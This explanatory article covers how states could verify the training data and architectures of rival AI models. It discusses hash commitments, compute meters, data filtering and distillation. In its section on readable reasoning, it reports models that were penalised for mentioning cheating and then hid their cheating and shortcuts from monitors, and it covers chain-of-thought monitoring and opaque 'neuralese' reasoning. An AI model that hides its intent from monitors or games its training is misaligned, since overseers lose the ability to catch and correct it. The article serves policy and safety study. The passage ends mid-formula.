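# Verifying which data and architectures a country's AI models use

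## What does it mean to verify a model's data and architecture?

An AI model is a very large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted until they turn an input, such as a question, into a useful output. Before this adjustment, developers choose the data the model will learn from and its architecture, which is the design of the network the numbers belong to. What the model can do depends heavily on these two choices. Verifying a model's data and architecture means checking what its developers say about them. For example, one country might check whether a rival's newest model learned from the genomes of dangerous viruses, or whether its network follows a design that both countries have agreed to allow.

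No treaty contains such rules today, but researchers have begun to work out how states could police one that did. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which the member states of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief for policymakers, lists things a verifier could check, including data, training practices, and the number and location of AI chips in use.

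To verify a model's data and architecture, a verifier has to look at how the model was made, because examining the finished model mostly doesn't work. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, current techniques for reading a model's inner workings are too weak to prove anything reliably to another party. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, that questioning the model through a public website is also not enough. Such questioning misses every model that a country keeps private, a dishonest developer may recognise the test and rig the answers, and a model's behaviour is a poor guide to how it was trained.

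### A training run from start to finish

Developers begin by collecting data, mostly from the internet, then clean it and remove duplicates. They also choose the model's architecture. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern model as a neural network, which is made up of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, or "weight". Most leading models use an architecture called the transformer, which picks out the parts of the input that matter most to one another.

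Training code then feeds the data through the network in batches. A language model is usually trained to predict the next piece of text. After each batch, the code measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The optimiser is the rule for computing these adjustments, and hyperparameters are settings that people choose in advance, such as the size of the adjustments. This long first stage, called pre-training, produces a general "base model". In post-training, developers refine the base model by training it on smaller, more selective datasets or by rewarding outputs they like.

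Frontier companies keep these details secret, so the best worked example comes from a non-profit, the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) describes a model with 32 billion weights. The model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic PDFs and code repositories. Its architecture is a transformer in which three of every four layers use only the last 4,096 tokens. Pre-training ran for about 9.5 days on 512 Nvidia H100 chips and another 35 days on 1,024 of them. Each update of the weights used about 8 million tokens, so there were well over 600,000 updates.

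The rest of the run was less straightforward. The team carried out the next stage, on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics and code, twice in parallel and then merged the results. Post-training took nine more days, partly because the team didn't know the right settings in advance. For one step, it tried four learning rates side by side, each on 256 chips. The whole process took about 56 days and cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. A full account of a model's training therefore has to include parallel and abandoned runs. Frontier training follows the same pattern at a larger scale. Bengio and colleagues estimate that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, sees economic reasons to keep a run under about nine months.

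During the training run, the code regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. *SwaFlow (2026)* documents an open family of language models and comes with 386 saved training states. Anyone can resume training from any of them and regenerate the exact data used in any step. With two neighbouring checkpoints and the data used between them, somebody else can test whether training on that data turns the first checkpoint into the second.

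Outsiders need no special methods to verify a model when its developer publishes everything. *Apertus 1.5 (2026)*, on a Swiss model, points readers to all the training datasets, the code and the major intermediate checkpoints. The verification problem arises because the most capable models' data, code and weights are trade secrets, and a government may well regard them as state secrets too.

### Why governments start from compute

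"Compute" is the computing power that goes into training or running a model, and people usually count it in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for training is six operations per weight per token: about two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. For Olmo 3 that gives

6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, the largest run in its published findings, or nearly 500 times as much.

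Governments have focused on compute for practical reasons. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that, of the three technical inputs to AI (data, algorithms and compute), only compute is easy to govern. Large clusters of chips are detectable because they fill buildings and draw a great deal of power. Chips can also be counted, and their owners can deny others access to them, which is much harder to do with an idea. Very few firms make the most advanced AI chips, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that TSMC alone makes roughly 90% of them.

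Outsiders already do a fair amount of this counting without anyone's permission. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and building permits to track construction and power demand. Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from the power capacity the company has disclosed, and got the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Any such inventory quickly goes out of date, because total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

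Data and code take up very little physical space. At around four bytes per token, the text used to train Olmo 3 would fit on a few hard drives, and its weights, at two bytes each, would fit on a memory stick. Baker and colleagues base their scheme on tracking chips because stored data and algorithms are too compact to track and electricity has too many other uses.

A rival can estimate from the number of chips in a country how much that country could train, but not what it trained. Shavit (2023) writes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that an outsider looking at a data centre cannot readily tell a socially useful training run from a criminal one, because both need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Shavit compares this to uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or bomb material depending on how long they run and how they are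 configured.

### Provers, declarations and commitments

Researchers borrow two terms from cryptography. The prover is the party that must show it follows the rules, and the verifier is the party that checks. Harack and colleagues note that each state may have to be both at once under an agreement between equals. Shavit models the prover as a "covert adversary", which is willing to break a rule, but only if it can still appear compliant. Such a prover will go to great lengths to cheat, but a high chance of exposure is enough to stop it.

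Verification starts from a declaration, the prover's confidential statement of what it did. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, the declaration covers an organisation's large clusters and how it used them, including weights, training data, code and some intermediate results. The list of clusters is less sensitive than the record of use; even the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The record of use contains an AI company's core intellectual property, so the verifier should be able to test it without reading it.

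A commitment makes the first step possible. It relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. With SHA-256, a standard choice, the hash has 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and capitalizing the "h" changes that to 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a large file from its hash or to find another file with the same hash.

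Suppose a developer hashes its training set in March, before the run, and gives the verifier the 64-character hash. In September the two sides hash the dataset again on a computer that both have secured. If someone has meanwhile deleted ten pages about nerve agents out of billions, the two hashes will not match. Engineers already use this technique for their own purposes. *Agaram 2.5B (2026)* reports that during the six-day training of a Tamil language model, the monitoring system recorded SHA-256 hashes of the data files, and at every check they matched those from the launch.

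A careful prover adds a long random string to the data before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone who suspects that the secret is "hello", or a particular public dataset, can hash their guess and compare the result with the commitment. The prover can also hash a dataset in a thousand pieces and commit to the list of hashes, so that it can later reveal one piece for inspection and keep the other 999 secret.

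A commitment fixes a file but proves nothing about how the developer used it. A developer could commit to a harmless dataset and train on something else. Shavit therefore proposes an independent record of training, in which firmware on the chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights. For each copy, the prover would have to produce a matching transcript of data, hyperparameters and checkpoints. The prover and verifier would then establish, with high probability, that retraining from the transcript would have led to those weights.

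### Why the unit is a country

A government can oversee its own companies through courts, fines and demands for records, but these tools don't reach companies in other countries. In the kind of international agreement Baker and colleagues describe, the prover can be a government that constrains the companies on its territory. The worry is that the government might instead help them cheat. It could have several firms keep consistent false records, direct state hackers to attack the monitoring equipment, or tamper with chips before they reach the data centre. Shavit asks that a verification system withstand attacks of this sort.

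It could also move a forbidden run elsewhere. Clean records at one company are not evidence about another company or a military laboratory, so the verifier needs an account of every large cluster in the country. Harack and colleagues judge that unilateral methods such as spying and satellite images can show the broad outline of a rival's investment in chips and power, but can't reliably show what computations the chips run. To learn that, the verifier needs the prover's cooperation.

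A developer can rent chips abroad, so ideally every state hosting large clusters would take part in verification. When a violation is discovered, the verifier may also struggle to tell whether the cloud provider or its customer is responsible, and whether a government backed them.

### Four claims to check

Baker and colleagues adapted a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, and split the task into four claims with their own labels.

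- 1.A: The declared workloads really happened as stated. A prover who names one dataset and trained on another violates this.
- 1.B: What the prover declared obeys the rules. A prover might honestly declare data that includes prohibited biological sequences and hope that nobody notices.
- 2.A: No large workload on the known chips is missing from the declarations.
- 2.B: There is no large hidden cluster, nor a scattered collection of chips that adds up to one.

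If all four hold, the country has not broken the rules through any large-scale use of AI chips. Only 1.B directly involves rules about data or architecture, but a verifier who checks only 1.B learns only about the models the prover chose to show.

Olmo 3 shows why 2.A is difficult. At the speed its developers report, training on 5.5 trillion tokens should have taken about 32 days on 1,024 chips, but the run used the equivalent of about 40. The developers mention crashes and other engineering problems, and there is no reason to doubt them, but a suspicious verifier would want to know that the extra eight days of computing were not used to train a second model.

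The scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. If a verifier would catch cheating with 95% probability on three of the claims and 30% on the fourth, a rational cheater would violate the fourth, so the overall chance of detection is close to 30%. A prover might also combine small violations of several claims into a large one. To guard against this, the paper suggests leaving a margin, such as setting the threshold for each claim at half the overall threshold.

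The paper discusses rules on "models, data, and code". "Code" here primarily means the model's architecture, optimiser and hyperparameters, so a limit on a network's design is a rule on code. The paper leaves aside formatting and other details that do not affect how the system behaves.

"Large-scale" means thousands of high-end chips working for several months, a threshold Olmo 3 would fall below. The threshold exempts small laboratories and personal computers from inspection, but it also limits how exact a rule on data can be. Baker and colleagues consider a rule covering 90% of a frontier model's training data feasible, but do not promise the same for 100%, because a developer could secretly add the rest with little compute. A developer could therefore break a ban on a small, dangerous body of material within that last 10%.

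## Why is a limit on computing power not enough?

A compute limit restricts how much arithmetic goes into a model but not what the model learns, because the same amount of arithmetic can process any text. Shavit lists the total compute of a training run and the properties of its data as separate things a verifier could establish, and an agreement could contain rules on either one. Parties that care only about the size of training runs can ignore data and architecture, but if they also care what goes into those runs, they need evidence that a compute check does not produce.

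A government that cannot tell useful training from dangerous training may try to stop both. Shavit's example is the US export controls of October 2022, which stopped the sale of high-performance chips to China. One reason for the controls was concern that the chips might help China develop weapons or commit human rights abuses, though the chips also have many harmless uses. Shavit thinks the two governments might be able to avoid or reverse such restrictions if they could agree on a list of permitted uses and verify that Chinese companies kept to it.

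### Two runs of the same size

The six-operations rule used above for Olmo 3 can be written as C ≈ 6ND, for compute C, N weights and D tokens. Suppose developer A trains a network of 500 billion weights on 33 trillion tokens, and developer B trains one of a trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens:

- A: 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- B: 6 × (1 × 10¹²) × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶ FLOP

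The totals differ by about 3%, well within the formula's error. An inspector who knew only the totals could not tell which developer was which, even though B's network is twice as large and A used nearly twice as much data. The formula also has no term for how the network's layers connect or for the subject of the text.

Suppose A replaces 0.1% of its training tokens, or 33 billion tokens, with papers on how to make viruses spread more easily. The number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D) have not changed, so the computing power used (C) has not changed. A perfectly accurate meter on every chip would give the same reading for both versions of the run.

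### What happens when only the data changes

Whether such a swap matters depends on how much a small part of the training data can change a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch. All the models had the same architecture, with 6.9 billion weights, and trained on 550 billion tokens, but some trained on almost no text about dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. To make up for the removed text, these filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice.

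The filter first flagged every document containing two or more terms from a list of keywords, which came to about 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A strict version of the filter removed all the flagged documents. A milder version passed them to a small AI classifier and kept the ones it classified as harmless.

Each training run took about 3.14 × 10²² FLOP, and building and running the milder filter added another 0.6–0.8%. (The 6ND formula gives only 2.3 × 10²² FLOP per run, mainly because it leaves out calculations that the training software repeated to save memory.)

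The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology that stands in for weapons knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so they first made two harder versions. One shows the model all four options, while the other measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without ever showing it the options together. Guessing scores about 25% on either version.

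| Training data | Biology, options shown | Biology, answers scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict filter, then milder filter in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering hardly reduced the models' general abilities. The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answers were scored separately, but they still beat chance by around ten points when the options were shown. Some of the knowledge may have survived, or the repaired test may still contain clues.

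The researchers also tried to put the knowledge back by training the finished models further on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models whose developers had added safeguards after training. By the 6ND formula, the attack used about 0.04% of the compute of the original run. It took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $70 at the Olmo 3 team's price of $2 per chip-hour. The text belongs to a collection of datasets and tests that cost its makers over $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that good data, rather than compute, may become the main obstacle for an attacker, in which case a compute limit would restrict the wrong input.

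There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. The models were small and weak, and were trained with about one three-thousandth of the compute used by developers A and B. Answering questions about biology is also very different from helping somebody build a weapon. And a filtered model can still use dangerous information it finds elsewhere. When the prompt included the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered well, so a model with a search tool might be able to look up what was filtered out of its training data. None of the defences tested withstood the combination of further training and this "open-book" test.

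Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. Other teams removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, and their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false biology documents, hoping to confuse their filtered models further, but the models' scores often went up. The choice of data clearly affects what a model knows at a given level of compute, but the direction of the effect isn't always obvious in advance. States that want a rule on some kind of data should test what removing it does, preferably on much larger models than these.

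### What compute checks reveal

In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish three things that AI chips could help certify. The first is the amount of computation. The second is the type of work, such as whether the chips are training a model or doing something unrelated to AI. The third, which they call detailed workload verification, covers properties of the model or dataset, such as whether the data includes material relevant to building weapons. They expect each to have its own technical requirements. The four mechanisms below are common proposals for enforcing compute rules, but none of them checks the content of a run.

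Nvidia's H100 chip already records its arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power use. In a version for verification, the chip would sign each reading with a secret key so that the verifier could tell which chip it came from. The readings show how much work the chip did and give some hints about the type of work. They don't show the subject of the data, because processing a page of virology takes the same multiplications as processing a page of recipes. Rivals can't yet trust even the count, because engineers designed the existing counters for debugging and firmware can access them, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 mechanisms. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough.

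**Location checks.** A server in a known place sends the chip a random challenge, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the location. According to Ansari, a network of a few dozen servers might cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, although an owner who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. A successful check shows roughly where a chip is, which is very useful for enforcing export controls. It doesn't show what the chip is running, because the reply is the same for any job.

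Large training runs use thousands of chips, which constantly have to exchange corrections to the weights. Answering users' questions takes far fewer chips, and little more than text has to pass in and out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates the difference for Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. A group of 128 H100 chips would need to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second to take part in a conventional training run, but only about 85 kilobytes a second to answer questions, or 1.5 million times less. Newer methods of spreading training over distant chips might reduce the training figure to 13 megabytes a second, which is still about 150 times what answering questions requires. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest, as an illustration, capping the group's outside connection at 125 kilobytes a second.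 Inspectors could check the cap by looking at the networking equipment and installing cameras, without seeing any code.

A cap like this is good evidence that the group is not part of a large training run, but the group can still do a lot by itself. At the speed Scher and Thiergart assume, 128 chips could train Llama 3.1 further on 305 million tokens of dangerous text in about four hours. Sending the text through the capped connection would take an hour and a half. Loading the model through the same connection would take 75 days, so the scheme has to allow occasional bursts of fast traffic.

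Under **offline licensing**, a regulator issues digital licences, each of which unlocks a fixed amount of work on one chip. When the chip has used up its licence, it shuts down or slows down, in one design to 1% of its normal speed. The licence carries the regulator's signature, the chip's identity and a serial number, so that the owner can't forge it, share it or use it twice. Intel already sells licences that unlock features of some of its chips. The scheme gives the regulator an upper limit on how much each chip has computed and a way to stop it. A regulator could also refuse to renew a licence until the owner proves which data it used, but that proof would have to come from another method.

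Patterns in power use and network traffic can help show what type of work chips are doing. Ansari reports that classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against an operator who disguises the work, and even an accurate one would only show that the chips were training a model, not which data or architecture the model used.

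Scher and Thiergart also consider high-level measurements of chips, as a group, unlikely to help verify a model's data or architecture. They find it more promising to rerun parts of the declared work or have secure hardware analyse the code, but they expect both approaches to need at least two years of development. This is the main practical reason to treat model properties as a separate goal. A state that invests only in meters, location checks and licences could become excellent at verifying compute and still be years away from verifying a rule on data.

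### The case for compute limits

Scher and Thiergart nevertheless built much of their own analysis around a compute threshold. They would prefer an agreement under which every frontier developer follows an approved safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to say which development is dangerous. A compute threshold is only a number, and large training runs are currently a rough proxy for danger. Scher and Thiergart also think countries with little trust in each other would find a compute threshold easier to accept.

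The difficulty of writing good rules is a serious objection to relying on data rules alone. Somebody has to decide in advance which content is dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their definition from an existing test, which negotiators could not do so easily. A ban on certain virology papers also does nothing about a model that turns out to be extremely good at hacking. A compute limit might prevent that model without anyone having predicted the danger, because, as MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work puts it, the most capable AIs tend to be those trained at the largest scale. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and Thiergart wrote their report.)

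Compute checks are also less intrusive. An inspector can count chips and examine cables without learning anything about how a model works, but to check data or architecture, an inspector or a trusted machine has to process the secret material itself. Scher and Thiergart suggest that in some futures, a country's AI code will be about as sensitive as the location of its nuclear weapons. Inspectors could read the code with little new technology, but a government seems very unlikely to agree to this except under great pressure.

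A check on data would also miss some of what a compute check misses. Shavit's scheme does not cover small training runs, so developer A might leave the virology papers out of the main run and add them later in a separate run, using about 0.1% of the compute. The argument for verifying content is stronger for rules about a large part of a run, such as which main datasets a developer used or what kind of network it trained.

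On the other hand, compute is likely to become a worse proxy over time, as Scher and Thiergart themselves expect. Better algorithms allow developers to reach a dangerous level of ability with less compute, and more of the danger may come from what happens after pre-training. Ansari describes four loopholes that other researchers have found in compute thresholds:

- A developer can take an existing model and improve it with further training that stays below the threshold.
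- It can transfer abilities from a larger model to a smaller one, for example by training the smaller model on the larger one's outputs.
- It can train a small model below the threshold and enlarge it afterwards.
- It can give the finished model more computing time to think about each answer.

In all four cases the compute figure may be correct and yet give a misleading picture of what the model can do.

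Cankaya's 2026 MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, starts from a list of rules that the United States and China might agree on. One of them would require frontier models to reason in text that people can follow and monitor, which rules out some architectures. Cankaya expects aggregate figures, such as a model's total training FLOP or the share of compute that goes into training, to reveal little about compliance with rules like this. Cankaya therefore calls for evidence that uniquely identifies every workload, which a verifier could in principle use to check almost any rule.

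This is a draft, and Cankaya asks readers whether it is trying to do too much. It contains no experiment to support the claim about aggregate figures, but one is hardly necessary for rules on content, since the example of developers A and B already shows that very different runs can have the same total. It remains uncertain whether anyone can collect such detailed evidence at an acceptable cost and without leaking secrets.

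Cankaya belongs to the same MIRI team that produced Scher and Thiergart's report, and I don't see a deep contradiction between their work. Scher and Thiergart ask how to verify a limit on size, while Cankaya asks how to verify an agreement that lets AI development continue under conditions. Checks on compute may be nearly enough if states want to stop or slow all large-scale training. But if states permit some large runs and prohibit others, they need to know which data and architectures those runs use.

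### The thresholds in law

The European Union has the best-known compute threshold in force. Under its AI Act, as Ansari describes it, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing a systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers A and B would both exceed the threshold about tenfold. The Act allows the threshold to be updated but has no formula for adjusting it automatically as training runs grow, and some researchers have recommended raising it to 10²⁶.

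*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million since 2 August 2026. According to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

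The United States set a federal threshold in October 2023, when Executive Order 14110 required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order also covered cloud companies with very large clusters. Another executive order revoked it in January 2025.

Both systems relied on developers to report their own compute, and Ansari finds that neither had an independent technical way to check the figures. So even the simpler of the two goals remains unverified in practice. Both also used compute mainly as a trigger for further requirements. The EU allows models above 10²⁵ FLOP but requires more of the companies that make them. The Commission can then demand details about a model and punish a company that refuses.

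## Which rules on data and architecture might states want to check?

The European Commission can demand a developer's records, but the AI Act contains no list of forbidden datasets or designs to compare them with. States that want such a list will have to express their concerns as measurable properties. For example, a verifier can test whether any training document contains a genetic sequence from a given list, but can't test a rule as broad as "No model may help terrorists".

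Baker and colleagues collected nine hypothetical rules for frontier models and sketched how each could become a rule on models, data and code:

| Purpose | Rule | What a verifier could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Test models regularly for security risks | Test results at set intervals of compute or performance |
| Safety | Reduce risks during development | Architecture, training data and code |
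| Safety | Reduce risks in large-scale use | Filters on inputs, checks on outputs |
| Safety | Halt work on a model with unmanageable risks | New versions of the model, or new outputs from it |
| Transparency | Disclose models, their compute or test results | Architecture and data, which determine training compute |
| Benefit-sharing | Give other countries access to a particular model | Whether the outputs come from that model |
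| Benefit-sharing | Give them access to one's best model | The same, plus a comparison with the developer's other models |
| Arms control | Limit frontier models specialised for military use | Training data, such as weapons data |
| Usage norms | Make widely used models follow agreed norms | Fine-tuning data and input filters |

These rules look very different, but checking compliance with them involves much of the same work. The verifier has to find out which models, data and code the developer actually used, and can then run whichever test the rule requires. Baker and colleagues leave open whether any particular rule would achieve its purpose, so a country might comply fully with a rule that does not improve safety.

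Cankaya starts from what the United States and China might plausibly sign, and lists five rules:

- Keep models' reasoning readable, and don't build frontier models that reason in "neuralese" (explained below), or at least don't give them high-stakes decisions or tools that act on the world.
- Report AI systems during and after training, with a cryptographic commitment to every checkpoint and the data used between checkpoints.
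- Get each system approved before using it, even inside the company.
- Ban certain uses, such as covert influence campaigns and fraud.
- Hold a safety summit once or twice a year.

Cankaya thinks the first four rules may need verification that works even against a determined cheater, and expects states' agreements to depend largely on what they can verify. Only the first rule restricts a model's design. The reporting rule doesn't forbid anything specific, but it would preserve the evidence needed to check almost any rule on data.

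### Pathogen sequences and weapons data

A ban on dangerous biological data is meant to stop models from helping people build weapons. Filtering experiments by O'Brien and colleagues give some reason to think it could work. Genetic sequences are the easiest material to write a rule for, because a sequence is a string of letters. The parties could list the pathogens and ban any document with, say, 200 consecutive letters that are at least 90% identical to part of a listed genome. DNA synthesis companies already screen orders in roughly this way.

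The threshold for a match is hard to choose. Harmless viruses share long stretches of sequence with dangerous relatives, so a loose threshold would exclude a lot of useful biological data, while a strict one would miss sequences that somebody has slightly altered. A complete list of dangerous sequences might also help an attacker.

Rules on ordinary text are much harder to check. No clear line separates a virology textbook from a weapons manual, and the keyword list in the filtering experiments also flagged many harmless documents. A developer could also translate the forbidden papers, or have another model rewrite them, so that they no longer matched anything on the list.

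States could instead regulate where data comes from and allow training only on approved sources. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the provenance of training data among the properties that a verifier could check now or soon. A rule on sources avoids arguments about individual documents, but an approved archive of scientific journals would still contain the papers that worried people.

### Models for military use

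States might want to limit military models to slow an arms race. Baker and colleagues suggest restricting the use of weapons data, so a rule might cap the share of training data that comes from weapons tests, radar recordings or targeting images. The main weakness, as they point out, is that a small model may be enough for a narrow military task. A model that recognises vehicles from a drone could need so few chips that the project would fall below their threshold.

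A rule that covers only "specialised" models can also be too narrow. A general-purpose model trained without classified data might still be very good at planning operations or finding weaknesses in a rival's software, and a rule on weapons data would not cover it.

States would also be more reluctant to allow checks on military training data than on almost anything else. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in sensitive domains such as weapons. Of the data rules discussed here, the one on military training data seems the least likely to win states' agreement.

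### Required safety training

Other rules would require certain data instead of banning it. Before releasing a model, developers usually fine-tune it (train it further on a small, selected dataset) to refuse dangerous requests. An agreement could make this compulsory and specify which examples to use. Baker and colleagues also mention fine-tuning that promotes respect for international agreements, individual rights and truthfulness. The United States and China would probably choose different examples for all three.

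A verifier could check that the developer trained on the agreed examples and that the model now in use is the one this training produced. The second check is essential because a little more training can undo what the first established. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that if AI chips contained processors that enforced such rules, a cheater would have to compromise many chips to evade rules on developing models, but only a few to evade rules on fine-tuning.

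A developer could also technically comply with the rule by training on the agreed examples with adjustments so tiny that the model hardly changed, so the rule also needs a test of the model's behaviour. If a model fails that test, the training record can still help show whether the safeguards never worked or somebody removed them. Baker and colleagues note that behaviour alone may not reveal this.

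### Training on another developer's model

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, often through its public service, and trains its own model to imitate the answers. A rule against distillation would mainly protect the investment of the stronger model's developer and the lead of that developer's country. It could also matter for safety, since distillation is one way around a compute limit.

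The US and Chinese governments already disagree about distillation. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, The Next Web, September 2026). *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models.

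Accounts differ on how much distillation has helped the Chinese companies. Reuters cites an unnamed US official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. An American company can search its own records for accounts that asked a suspicious number of questions, but those records don't show what happened to the answers. The Chinese companies' training data would show that, but no agreement gives anyone a way to check it.

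A workable rule might allow no more than 0.1% of a model's training tokens to come from a foreign developer's model without permission. The limit can't be zero because people post chatbot answers online, so any large collection of web pages will contain some. To check the rule, the American company could supply hashes of its models' answers, and a computer that both sides trust could look for the same hashes in the Chinese company's data. Changing one word in an answer changes its hash and would defeat exact matching, so the computer would also have to look for similar text. If the rule applied equally to both countries, American companies' training data would have to undergo the same test, which they might not want.

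### Reasoning that people can't read

The most contested proposal about architecture concerns how models work through hard problems. A language model produces text one token at a time, making one pass through its layers for each token. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that even today's best models can't solve a complex problem in a single pass. Instead, they write down intermediate steps, read them back and continue from there. These notes are called the chain of thought, and people can read them.

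The network processes information as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, but at the end of each pass it has to reduce the result to one token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 5,000 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 80,000 bits. *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs* explains that this bottleneck frustrates developers because the model spends effort on words like "the" and "is", and because some useful thoughts may not fit into language at all.

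A model that reasons in neuralese feeds vectors back into itself instead of text, so more of its reasoning happens where nobody can read it. In COCONUT, an experimental method from Meta, the vector at the end of one pass becomes an input to the next. A "looped transformer" is a milder version of this that sends the vector through the same layers several times before producing a token.

In the July 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere argued that when a task is hard enough, a model has to use its chain of thought as working memory, so a monitor that reads it has a chance of noticing bad intentions before the model acts. They warned that new architectures could end this opportunity, as could training that rewards the model for how its reasoning looks. They asked developers to measure how well people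 can monitor their models' reasoning and to publish the results.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable without any change to the architecture. In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025), OpenAI reported that when it penalised a model for writing about cheating, the model mostly went on cheating and hid its intent. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes the same problem at Google, where a training run mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An inspector who checked only the architecture would have found nothing wrong, so a rule to protect readable reasoning would also have to cover the training code, for example by banning any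 reward or penalty computed from the chain of thought.

The worry about architecture gained a real example in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used a new technique in its Astra model. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) identifies the technique as looping in part of the network, which makes the model cheaper to run. Several critics worried less about Astra than about the precedent, which they expected other companies to follow and extend. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had co-written the position paper, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. He added that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023.

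Outsiders had no direct way to check that figure. Public access wouldn't have helped much because, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI shows users only summaries of its models' reasoning. Google's API returns only a cryptographically signed stand-in for the reasoning, while Anthropic has a setting that returns the raw text.

### Can such a rule be defined?

Cankaya calls a chain of thought monitorable if the model needs it to do its tasks, and if it reflects the model's goals and actions accurately enough for supervisors to follow them almost in real time. This definition describes what people want but is difficult to test. Every model can do some tasks without writing out its reasoning, so the parties would have to agree which tasks count. To check whether the written reasoning is accurate, a verifier would also need another way to know what the model was doing.

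*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) defines a model as using neuralese if its architecture lets internal values pass through some part of the network an arbitrary number of times without becoming something discrete, such as a token. An inspector could check this by reading the code. But the definition doesn't cover a model that writes gibberish, because gibberish consists of tokens. Taken literally, it also doesn't cover a model that always loops exactly 50 times, because the number of loops is fixed.

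A number with a limit would close that loophole. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, building on work at Google DeepMind, proposes counting the longest chain of calculations that a system can perform without passing through readable text. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

layers × (4 log₂ *width* + log₂ *text length* + 17),

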